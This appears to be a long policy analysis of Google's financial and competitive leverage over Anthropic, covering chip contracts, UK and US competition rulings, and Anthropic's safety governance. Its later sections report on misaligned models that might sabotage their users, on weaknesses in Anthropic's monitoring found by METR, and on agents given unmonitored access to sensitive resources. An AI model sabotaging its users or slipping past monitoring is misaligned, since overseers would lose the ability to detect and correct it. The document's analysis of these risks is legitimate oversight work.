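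If Google didn't supply the chips, Anthropic would probably not have to pay the full minimum payment, but it would still be without them. To end the contract, Anthropic would have to show that Google had committed a serious breach and failed to fix it. A delay of a few weeks with a plausible technical explanation would rarely qualify.

Google's role as a supplier and sales channel gives it its easiest way to put pressure on Anthropic. Google is unlikely to cancel a $121 billion contract over a disagreement about safety, but it could delay Anthropic's next block of chips by a month and lose very little, because it could use them for Gemini in the meantime. No public evidence shows that Google has done anything like this.

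Anthropic warned in a draft of its prospectus that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and reduce its access to computing, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese article based on Reuters' account of the draft. Companies list every risk they can think of in prospectuses, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that Anthropic expects Google to misbehave.

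### Why moving a model takes time

Anthropic could copy a finished AI model, which is a very long list of numbers, from a Google data centre to an Amazon one fairly quickly, but making it run well there is harder. Engineers write programs that control which numbers each chip fetches from memory, when it multiplies them, and when it passes the results to other chips. A program that keeps a TPU busy may leave another kind of chip idle much of the time, or may not run on it at all.

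The way a supplier connects its chips also affects how engineers divide up a model. Converge Digest describes Amazon systems in which 64 Trainium chips share six terabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so it would fit in one group with room for its working data. Training the same model takes several times as much memory, so engineers would have to spread it over several groups. Google instead connects its TPUs using switches that redirect beams of light between racks. A division of the model that works well on one system could congest the connections between chips on the other.

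After moving a model to a different kind of chip, engineers have to check the results. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, and software for one chip can contain faults that never appear on another. In the summer of 2025, after some of Claude's answers had become worse, Anthropic traced two of the problems to its TPU systems. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. If Anthropic moved a model in a hurry, it might also have to repeat some safety tests to make sure the model still behaved as expected.

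Anthropic has already done much of the work of adapting its software to different chips. It runs Claude on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD, and it says it manages them all "as a single, fungible pool". It therefore has engineers who know each system and working versions of its software for all of them, which puts it in a much stronger position than a company that had used only TPUs. When it expanded its use of TPUs in 2025, Anthropic still called Amazon its "primary training partner".

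Calling the chips "fungible" is probably too strong, though. Neowin's *Anthropic bets tens of billions on Google TPUs* notes that they have different strengths, including Nvidia's mature software and Trainium's close integration with the work of Anthropic's researchers. Customer requests are easy to send to one system or another because each is a small, separate job. Moving a training run halfway through would be much more disruptive, since it can occupy thousands of connected chips for months.

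The biggest obstacle to Anthropic leaving Google quickly is finding spare chips. Amazon and Microsoft can't hand over capacity they have already promised to other customers, and new data centres take time to build. Under Anthropic's April 2026 agreement with Google and Broadcom, the first capacity was not due until 2027, even though both companies were willing to supply it. If Anthropic had to replace Google, it would probably have to wait at least as long for most of the new chips.

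### Claude in Google's shop

A business that already keeps its data with Google Cloud may find it easier to buy Claude through Vertex AI and pay for it on its Google bill than to approve a new supplier.

Anthropic depends on sales through cloud marketplaces much more than it used to. They brought in 11% of its revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. EconoTimes reports 48% for the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion. Reuters estimates that Anthropic paid the cloud companies roughly 16 cents of every dollar from these sales in 2025. If that rate still applied, it paid them about $1.25 billion in the first half of 2026.

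Anthropic hasn't published Google's share of these sales. The 2025 figure covers Amazon and Google together, and Microsoft now sells Claude too. If Google brought in a third of marketplace sales, it would account for 16% of Anthropic's revenue, or nearly $11 billion a year at the third-quarter 2026 pace. The one-third figure is only illustrative, and the true share could be much higher or lower.

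Google could favor Gemini while still selling Claude. It could show Gemini first, discount it, or pay its sales staff more for selling it. Anthropic also told investors that the cloud companies can see its prices and terms, and that this might affect how they allocate computing and promote its models. Google's Gemini team would find that information useful, unless the contracts or Google's own rules kept the team from seeing it.

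The cloud companies also collect customer payments for Anthropic. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and 60% of that, about $545 million, was due through Amazon and Google. A dispute could delay those payments, but the amount is small compared with Anthropic's present cash.

Google's marketplace gives it less leverage over Anthropic than its chip supply does. Anthropic has its own contracts with the customers, who can get the same models from Amazon, Microsoft or Anthropic. If Google dropped Claude, some customers would stay with Google because moving their data is inconvenient, but those who prefer Claude would have a reason to move other cloud business to Amazon as well.

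### What Google has at stake

Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's minimum payments average about 4% of Alphabet's yearly revenue, compared with about 2% of Microsoft's and 1.5% of Amazon's. So Google depends on Anthropic's business more than the other two cloud companies do, but it could lose that business without serious damage.

Google has much more to lose as a shareholder. Its stake was worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, or about nine years of minimum payments. If Anthropic's share price fell by 11%, Google would lose as much on paper as a year of those payments is worth. A supply cut that seriously delayed Claude could easily cause a fall that large.

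Still, the people at Google who allocate chips may not think like shareholders. An executive whose bonus depends on Gemini might take chips from Anthropic even if Alphabet lost money overall. Alphabet's senior managers could overrule that executive, but only if they noticed and cared enough to step in. Google's stake therefore protects Anthropic better against an open break with Google than against small delays in getting chips.

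Anthropic is also valuable to Google as proof that other companies will trust TPUs with their most important work. Neowin called Anthropic an "anchor customer" for Google's newest chips, which compete with Nvidia's. If Google mistreated Anthropic, other AI companies, especially those that also compete with Gemini, would hesitate to depend on TPUs.

Broadcom would probably resist a break between Google and Anthropic as well. Its supply agreement with Anthropic is worth about 39% of Broadcom's revenue each year, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Google needs Broadcom to make TPUs, so it can't ignore the damage that cutting off Anthropic's supply of new chips would do to Broadcom.

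Anthropic's other suppliers give it some protection, but not all of them are more dependable than Google. SpaceXAI is due to provide capacity worth about $3.1 billion a month, more than twice the average Google minimum. It also makes Grok, another competitor to Claude, and after March 2027 it can cancel all of that capacity with 90 days' notice. On its own, this right to cancel gives SpaceXAI a stronger threat than Google has, but SpaceX would lose a customer whose payments equal about 63% of its revenue.

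Smaller suppliers include CoreWeave, Nscale, Lambda and Akamai, which has a seven-year contract for about $11.6 billion. Anthropic could ask them for more capacity, but none could quickly replace Google.

### Who would lose more from a break?

If Google stopped supplying computing to Anthropic and stopped selling Claude, Anthropic would have to manage without both while a long court case over the contract continued. Google's share of Anthropic's computing isn't public, but 30% seems a reasonable guess. The average minimum payment to Google equals about 42% of what Anthropic was spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026, but payments probably start low and grow as Google delivers more capacity.

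In the first year after losing 30% of its computing, Anthropic could keep serving its customers by taking the whole cut from research. If research had been using 70% of the original total, it would be left with 40%, a reduction of more than two-fifths. New models would arrive late, and managers would have to choose between training them faster and testing them more thoroughly. Anthropic would also lose some of the customers who buy Claude through Google. It has the cash to pay high prices for replacement chips, but few would be available in time.

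Google would lose perhaps $16.5 billion in revenue and could recover much of it by renting the chips to others. If Anthropic's share price fell by 30%, Google would also lose about $45 billion on paper. Google might well lose more in dollars than Anthropic, but it could operate almost as before, while Anthropic might fall a generation behind its competitors. Anthropic's managers would therefore have much more reason to fear a break, and Google would have the advantage in a dispute that both sides expected to end within a year.

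Over five years, Anthropic would have time to order other chips and build sites for them. Its minimum payments to Google over that period come to about $82 billion. If replacement capacity cost 20% more, Anthropic would pay about $16 billion extra, a large but bearable sum for a company that earned $17 billion in a single quarter. Google would lose those payments, some later TPU orders, and its best advertisement for the chips. If Anthropic recovered, so would Google's stake, but Anthropic would then be a competitor with a grievance, buying its computing elsewhere. Google would probably lose at least as much money as Anthropic over the five years.

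That estimate assumes that Anthropic keeps enough of its work on chips other than TPUs. If TPUs made up 70% of its fleet, as 22V Research expects, Anthropic would have far more to replace, and Google's refusal to supply the next generation would harm it for several years. Anthropic can limit Google's future leverage by keeping Trainium and Nvidia systems large enough to train its best models, even when TPUs would be cheaper.

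Google's leverage also depends on the chip market. While chips are scarce, Google can easily find other customers, but Anthropic would struggle to find other suppliers. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic could easily find chips elsewhere and Google would badly want Anthropic's payments, but Anthropic might be unable to make them. It would have to ask Google for lower minimums or more time, and Google could ask for something in return, such as a promise to buy only TPUs or a say in Anthropic's plans. Anthropic's cash makes this unlikely in the next year or two, but it becomes more likely later in the decade if revenue stops growing while the bills keep rising.

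## What have competition authorities concluded?

Britain's competition authority decided in November 2024 that Google could not materially influence Anthropic's commercial policy. In the United States, government staff studied the partnership and raised concerns but reached no conclusion, and a judge refused to make Google report its future AI investments. All of this preceded Google's $40 billion commitment, and none of it addressed whether Anthropic could make safety decisions that cost Google money.

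### What counts as influence in British law

The CMA can refer a deal for an in-depth merger investigation only if two businesses have come under common ownership or control. The deal must also meet a threshold for sales in Britain or for the companies' share of a market there. If the deal has already gone through, the CMA has four months to refer it, starting from completion or from when the main facts became public, whichever is later.

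Control can require much less than a majority of the votes. "Material influence" is enough, which is the ability to affect how a company behaves in its market, including its strategic direction and commercial goals. No fixed percentage of shares determines whether an investor has it. British companies need 75% of the votes cast to pass a special resolution, such as a change to their constitution, so a shareholder with more than 25% can block one. A smaller stake may be enough if many shareholders don't vote. For example, if only half the shares were voted, an investor with 14% of all shares would cast 28% of the votes.

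Google had no votes in Anthropic, so the authority had to look for influence elsewhere.

### The evidence in the British inquiry

The CMA learned of Google's side letter in April 2024, 18 months after the companies signed the first version, and only because it was examining Amazon's investment in Anthropic. According to the timetable in the CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024), it invited comments that July, opened a formal inquiry on October 24 and announced its decision on November 19.

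The authority considered Google's shares, rights and contracts together, since several weak sources of influence might be strong in combination. It also asked about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic replied that, to its knowledge, no trustee had ever worked at Google. Three of the four current trustees joined after that reply, so it doesn't cover them.

Google's right to advise Anthropic's managers was a more plausible source of influence. The CMA accepted that such a right could help an investor influence a company, but gave it little weight because other investors, whose interests might differ from Google's, had similar rights. It also accepted that Anthropic's managers might defer to Google because it knows the AI business well, but argued that Amazon and other investors know it well too.

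This argument is convincing when the investors disagree. If Google wanted Anthropic to stop using Amazon's chips, Amazon would object. But a long safety delay could cost both companies money, and Amazon might then add to the pressure on Anthropic.

The authority also examined whether Anthropic depended on Google for computing, sales or money. In an earlier case about Microsoft and the French AI company Mistral, it had explained that a supply contract can create material influence if the developer becomes dependent enough on the supplier. Anthropic bought computing from Amazon as well as Google, sold Claude through several channels, and kept raising money from various investors. The law firm Weil thinks the non-exclusive contracts were central to the decision.

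But a company with two suppliers may still fear losing one of them, and the CMA acknowledged that non-exclusive contracts don't rule out influence. It therefore read many of the companies' internal documents, which showed a lot of contact between Google and Anthropic, mostly about technical work under the computing and distribution agreements. The CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests when setting its commercial policy.

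The documents are the most valuable part of the inquiry because they show how the companies behaved, not just what their contracts allowed. But outsiders can't check the authority's reading of them. The public version of the decision omits Google's percentage stake, its share of Anthropic's computing, and one whole item in the analysis of shareholder influence.

### Why Britain did not investigate further

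Because the CMA found no material influence, it had no power to continue and never decided whether the partnership harmed competition. Anthropic's British sales were also below the £70 million threshold then in force. The CMA did not decide whether the market-share test was met, although it described Claude and Gemini as two of the leading models.

The finding is stronger because the legal standard for continuing the investigation was low. The authority had to decide only whether it "is or may be the case" that the two companies had come under common control. It could have continued without being sure that Google had material influence over Anthropic, but it didn't think the evidence supported even the weaker claim that Google may have had it.

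### What the American study found

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law alongside the Justice Department, can order companies to provide information for a study without accusing them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) presents what its staff learned, mostly from documents the companies supplied through September 2024.

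To protect trade secrets, the staff rarely named the companies behind a particular finding. They wrote that "at least one" partnership let a cloud company's executives advise the AI developer, and that at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The British inquiry confirms that Google had a right to advise Anthropic, but it isn't clear whether Google also got advance notice. If it did, it could have objected to a safety decision before Anthropic made it final.

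At least one developer could not release a new model itself until the model was available on its partner's cloud. A cloud company with that right could delay a release by preparing its systems slowly, but it couldn't force an early one. The staff's concerns about exclusive computing contracts apply more clearly to Microsoft and OpenAI, since Google's agreements with Anthropic were non-exclusive.

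The spending figures are easier to connect to Google because they come from public reports. Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud, more than the whole investment. The FTC staff called this "circular spending" and noted that it might reduce what a cloud company could lose on its investment. One cloud company wrote internally that it could rent the equipment to others or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

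The staff also found that cloud companies received sensitive information. At least one saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. One company's internal document described a risk that cloud companies would end up "cloning" their partners' research. Such information could help Gemini without giving Google any say in Anthropic's decisions. It might still affect safety, because Anthropic's managers would be more reluctant to delay a model if they thought Google could quickly copy their work.

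Switching cloud providers can also take a long time. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later.

### What the study could not conclude

The FTC staff did not say that any of the partnerships was illegal or had reduced competition. They had questioned only the five partners, and would have needed evidence from other companies in the market to judge the effect on competition. They also did not try to determine whether a cloud company had changed any particular decision at an AI developer.

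The staff's section on possible harms divided the commission. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) supported publishing the study but called that section speculation, and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined the statement. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, was more confident than the staff. She said in the FTC press release that the report showed how such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI.

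Ferguson became chair three days after writing the statement. His criticism of the predictions is fair, but it doesn't weaken the staff's account of the contracts, which he thought the public deserved to see.

### Should Google have had to sell its stake?

In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search by paying phone makers, browser developers and wireless carriers billions of dollars to make its search engine the default. Google's stake in Anthropic became relevant when the court had to choose a remedy, because people had begun asking chatbots such as Claude questions they would once have typed into Google.

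That November, the government proposed that Google sell any stake in a rival search or question-answering AI company within six months. The US Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment* (2024) argued that such investments could stifle new competitors or reduce their incentive to challenge Google. This argument doesn't depend on Google having voting rights, because a start-up might avoid competing too hard with an investor if it hopes for more money.

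Anthropic told the court that the proposal had "blindsided" it, according to MLex's *Anthropic 'blindsided' by DOJ remedy proposal in Google case, US court told* (2025). In a filing quoted by PYMNTS's *Anthropic Tries to Halt Government's Plans for Google*, it argued that ending its relationship with Google would harm both Anthropic and competition. The law firm Mintz (2025) describes a February 2025 filing in which a Google-backed AI company, evidently Anthropic, warned that a forced sale would lower its market value and seriously affect its ability to develop products.

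The government opposed Anthropic's request to take part in the case. MLex's *DOJ asks US judge to block Anthropic intervention in Google search monopoly* (2025) reports that one of the government's reasons was that Google adequately represented Anthropic's interests. The two companies wanted the same result on this question, but that argument was about who should be heard in court and doesn't show that Google controlled Anthropic.

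On March 7, 2025, the government dropped its proposal for a forced sale. The US Department of Justice explained in its *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) that new evidence had shown a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The department was still worried that Google could use its capital to influence AI companies, so it asked the court to require Google to give notice of future investments instead.

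Anthropic wanted to comment on that proposal too, but the judge refused, according to an April report (Perlman, 2025, *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix*). In a brief filed with two technology industry groups, Anthropic argued that without Google's investments in companies like itself, only the largest technology companies, including Google, would dominate advanced AI (quoted in techpartner.news, *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment*). The argument had some force because few other investors could then supply billions of dollars, but it is weaker now that Anthropic has raised more than $100 billion from other investors in a single month.

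### The court's remedy

The US Department of Justice (2025) still defended the notice requirement in May, arguing that Google's search business gave it an advantage in AI. The judge rejected the requirement in September, holding in *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) that it "bears no relationship to Google's anticompetitive conduct". Google had broken the law through its contracts for distributing search, and a remedy has to fit the violation, so the ruling doesn't mean the judge thought Google's stake in Anthropic was harmless.

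The remedy does help Anthropic as a competitor. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (December 2025) bars Google from paying phone makers, or licensing its apps to them, on condition that they keep rival AI products such as Claude off their phones.

If the judge had accepted the notice requirement, it would probably have covered Google's April 2026 investment. The government could then have examined the terms before Google paid, though it would still have needed legal grounds to stop the deal. Ordinary US merger rules require advance notice of many large purchases of voting shares, but Google's shares in Anthropic generally have no vote. The authorities can still challenge a purchase that may substantially lessen competition, even if it doesn't give the buyer control.

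A forced sale would be much more disruptive today than in March 2025, when 14% of Anthropic was worth about $8.6 billion at the latest valuation. Google's present stake was worth about 17 times as much at the public offering price.

### Which British findings still hold?

The British authority based its decision on the information available in November 2024 and on the partnership "in its current form". The table compares the authority's main evidence with the situation in late 2026.

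| Evidence in 2024 | Position in late 2026 | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Google had no votes or board seat | Its Class N shares generally have no vote, and it elects no directors | Yes |
| Other investors had similar consultation rights | It isn't clear which of these rights outlasted the public offering | Uncertain |
| Amazon was Anthropic's primary cloud provider | Google's minimum contract is larger than Amazon's | Needs a new assessment |
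| Anthropic sold Claude through several channels | Microsoft now sells Claude too | Yes, more strongly |
| Anthropic had several sources of money | It can also sell shares to the public | Yes, more strongly |
| Internal documents showed no deference to Google | The documents predate the larger deal | Only for the earlier period |
| British sales were below £70 million | Worldwide revenue was $33.2 billion in nine months | Almost certainly not |

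The most important change is that Anthropic would now need a year or more to replace most of the computing Google supplies. Anthropic still has several suppliers, but the test is whether it depends on Google enough to let Google influence its policy. It also depends on Google for money much less than it did in 2024. A new inquiry would have to weigh these changes against each other, and the earlier decision doesn't show what it would conclude.

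Anthropic's British sales would probably no longer prevent a CMA review. Parliament has raised the sales threshold to £100 million, but Anthropic would exceed it on its 2026 figures if British customers provided half a percent of its revenue. The CMA would still have to find that Google has material influence over Anthropic. If it concluded that the November 2026 share purchase had helped create that influence, it would have until at least March 20, 2027 to refer the deal for an in-depth investigation.

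### Influence without control

Anthropic welcomed the British decision and described itself as "an independent company", the East Anglian Daily Times reported. Joel Bamford, who ran the authority's merger work, said more narrowly that Google had not acquired the ability to materially influence Anthropic's "commercial policy", in a statement quoted by Computer Weekly.

Google could affect a safety decision at Anthropic without having material influence over the company. Suppose Google's engineers persuade Anthropic to remove a page from a research paper because the page describes a weakness that Claude and Gemini share. Other developers never learn about the weakness, but Anthropic keeps selling the same models at the same prices and its strategy doesn't change, so a competition authority could reasonably find no material influence.

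If Anthropic's managers avoided proposing the paper because they expected Google to dislike it, the CMA would find that reason even harder to prove from documents.

The decision is evidence that Google was not regularly directing Anthropic's business before 2025. Regular direction would have required meetings, messages and instructions, and the authority would probably have noticed some of them. It could much more easily have missed a single concession that a few managers made without mentioning Google in writing.

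## Who makes safety decisions at Anthropic?

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final decision to release a powerful model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of it afterwards. They have to approve it only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous too. As an investor, Google has no formal part in the decision, but its conduct as a competitor can change what Anthropic has promised to do.

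### What Anthropic has promised

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 covers four catastrophic dangers. A model might help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. It might help a well-funded team develop new weapons of these kinds by replacing the rare experts the team would need. A misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) might sabotage a company or government that relied on it. And a model might automate research, especially AI research, so quickly that the other dangers arrived before anyone was ready.

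For each danger, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do. It also lists stricter measures it thinks the whole industry should adopt, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Crossing a danger threshold therefore doesn't automatically stop a release, but Anthropic has to explain publicly why it thinks the benefits justify the risk.

The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic covers its legal duties under laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions for models used only inside the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts the exchange that followed, in which Dario Amodei defended the framework and the looser scaling policy as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when the technology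 changes every few months, but it also means that Anthropic's managers could give way to commercial pressure without breaking a law.

| Step | Who acts | Google's formal place |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Anthropic's staff, sometimes with outside testers | None |
| Writing the risk report | Anthropic's staff | None |
| Approving the report and any release plans | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | None |
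| Checking major contracts against the policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer | It is the other party to some of them |
| Approving a case that relies on rivals' risks | The board and the trust | None, but Gemini may be part of the case |
| Publishing the report | Anthropic | Its contracts may give Anthropic a reason to leave things out |
| Full outside review | Reviewers whom the trust has approved | Excluded, because it has a financial interest in Anthropic |

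### Testing the model

If Anthropic trains a model much more capable than anything it sells, its staff test what the model can do and how it behaves, and they may invite outsiders to test it too. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model METR had tested had completed. It still misread subtle instructions at times, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about what to measure.

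METR couldn't find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities because it didn't have enough hard tasks. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on information from Anthropic.

Anthropic has the same difficulty with its own tests. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated, meaning models now score too close to the top to be told apart. In February, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached an earlier version of its research threshold required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

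An investor's interests can easily influence subjective safety assessments. If a test has a fixed danger threshold and the model clearly exceeds it, managers who want to sell the model have little room to dispute the result. But if the evidence consists of experts' estimates, they can give more weight to the reassuring ones without consciously cheating. Google takes no part in these judgements, though it supplies many of the chips that Anthropic's testers need.

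The threshold for automated AI research matters most to outside oversight because a model that crosses it can trigger a required external review. Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double speed, they would make two years of progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

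*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, calls this a very high bar. Under the July version, Anthropic also doesn't treat the doubling test as met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles offset the gain, so that overall progress stays steady. Its reason is that the threshold should detect runaway acceleration, and steady progress may stay steady. That is sensible, but it means AI could come to do most of Anthropic's research without triggering the compulsory review.

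### Two people approve it

Staff write up the evidence in a risk report and ask colleagues to look for weak arguments and missing evidence. They usually ask trusted outside experts as well. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether any release can go ahead.

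Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so it may well release a model between them. If the new model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis when it releases the model. The officer approves such decisions, but the policy doesn't require the board or the trust to see the analysis first. If Anthropic uses a model only internally, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. The model might already be doing research inside the company during that time.

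Both decision-makers work for Anthropic, and one of them, Amodei, would lose money on his shares if a delay lowered their price. Google can't approve or reject their decision. But if Google still has its right to advise Anthropic's managers, it could bring up a release date with Amodei in an ordinary business meeting. The safety process has no rule against this, and Anthropic wouldn't have to record it in the risk report.

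The Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. If Google wanted a contract requiring Anthropic to offer every new Claude model on Google Cloud within a week of finishing its training, the officer ought to object, because a week would leave too little time for tests. The policy doesn't specify whether an objection would block the contract, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish the officer's conclusions. The review would also probably miss subtler pressures, such as Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, which don't contradict anything in the policy.

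Employees are the other internal check. At least 200 of them get the complete risk report, and staff with ordinary clearance get a version with minimal redactions. They can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. If managers softened a conclusion to protect a launch date, many employees could notice and make the launch embarrassing for the company, though they couldn't stop it.

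### The board and its safety committee

After approving a risk report, the chief executive and the officer must promptly send the board their decision, the report and the internal criticism. The directors can still order a halt, but by then they may have to withdraw a model that customers are already using, which is harder than postponing a release.

The board also approves changes to the policy and gets quarterly updates on reported breaches. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly.

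Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. KSL reported that its members in late October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The trust chose both. The Responsible Scaling Policy refers only to the full board and gives the committee no task. Boards normally use such committees to study a subject more closely than all the directors have time to, and Delaware law lets a board delegate much of its authority to them. The two members could ask to see a model's test results before its release, but the policy doesn't require anyone to provide them.

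Narasimhan's experience is relevant because Novartis has to satisfy regulators that a drug is safe before selling it, whereas Anthropic mostly judges for itself whether its models are safe.

### What the trust can ask for, and what it can block

The trust gets the same documents as the board, at the same time, along with regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards. Since April 2026 it has also had the right to request an external review of all or part of a risk report, which Anthropic must then arrange. The review can be public or private. Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers but only has to consult the board.

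A private review could be especially useful if the trustees doubted a claim about a new model but didn't want to alarm its users. They could get an expert opinion before deciding whether to press the directors. But the policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, and Anthropic doesn't have to delay a release while the trustees wait.

According to loops, the charter in force before the public offering gave the trust a right to advance notice. That right would have applied if Google had offered to buy a copy of an advanced Claude model. The trustees couldn't have forbidden the sale, but they could have replaced any of their own four directors who refused to stop it. Running Claude in Google's data centres probably didn't count as a transfer, since Anthropic keeps control of the model. It isn't clear whether the notice right survived the offering.

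The trust comes closest to a veto when Anthropic relies on what it calls marginal risk, the danger its model adds to that from other companies' models. For example, tests might show that a new Claude model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and that Anthropic's filters stop most but not all attempts. Anthropic might argue that selling Claude would make little difference because Gemini already gives as much help. If that argument plays a major role in the decision to release the model, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report.

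It makes sense to require extra approval for this argument, because if every AI company used it, each might release a dangerous model on the ground that its rivals' models were no better. But the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and would presumably decide whether an argument plays a "major role". An officer who wanted to avoid a vote could rewrite the case to rely more on the filters. The trustees could complain, but they would see the report only after its approval, and Anthropic might have released the model by then.

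The board could also take the veto away, because it can change the policy after consulting the trust, without the trust's consent. The trustees would then have only their slower power to replace directors.

### Google's influence as a competitor

Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its rivals' progress. Anthropic has promised to delay a model that crosses the automated-research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will cross it soon. It would delay the model as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Rapid progress on Gemini could therefore end the delay without Google contacting anyone at Anthropic or even knowing about the delay.

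Google could also make Anthropic more careful. Anthropic has promised that if every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for its safety, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay its own models until it has done so. The promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't make that case, so Google couldn't trigger it alone. If Google developed a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic would have to make a serious effort to match it, but wouldn't have to delay a model.

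Anthropic can also pause in other circumstances, and writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so. It says it doesn't promise more because if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. Critics can reply that this reasoning makes a company's level of caution depend on its most reckless rival.

Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading AI company to invest too little in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. If that is right, Google may affect Anthropic's safety decisions more by competing through Gemini than by owning Anthropic shares. Selling the shares wouldn't remove the competitive pressure, since Google would still be building Gemini.

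### METR's review of the August report

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on its models as of July 15. It had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on four claims. The models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The misbehaviour that Anthropic knows about would probably do little harm. The models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would have a fair chance of preventing it. The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude, even though the report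 assesses whether Claude can be trusted.

METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

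The review supports Anthropic's conclusion about the models it had in July. It is much weaker evidence that the same process would catch a dangerous model next year. A model that is safe because its capabilities are limited becomes less safe as Anthropic improves it, unless the safeguards improve too.

From examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues also concluded that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version did contain some embarrassing admissions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several, including a case in which AI agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions, and a production run in which Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. But outsiders, including people deciding whether to buy Anthropic's shares, got a more reassuring picture of its monitoring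 than METR did.

The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic reviewed their text but redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions during that review. Anthropic would have no such veto over the full external review in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is required only when the report on a highly capable model is significantly redacted. Those reviewers would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish what they liked.

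METR also published its review late, on October 20, more than two months after the risk report and more than four months after its own summary of the Mythos 5 tests. An outside review that late is unlikely to change the decision it examines, though it can improve the next one.

### Better access, but more secrets

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. It also gave them company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

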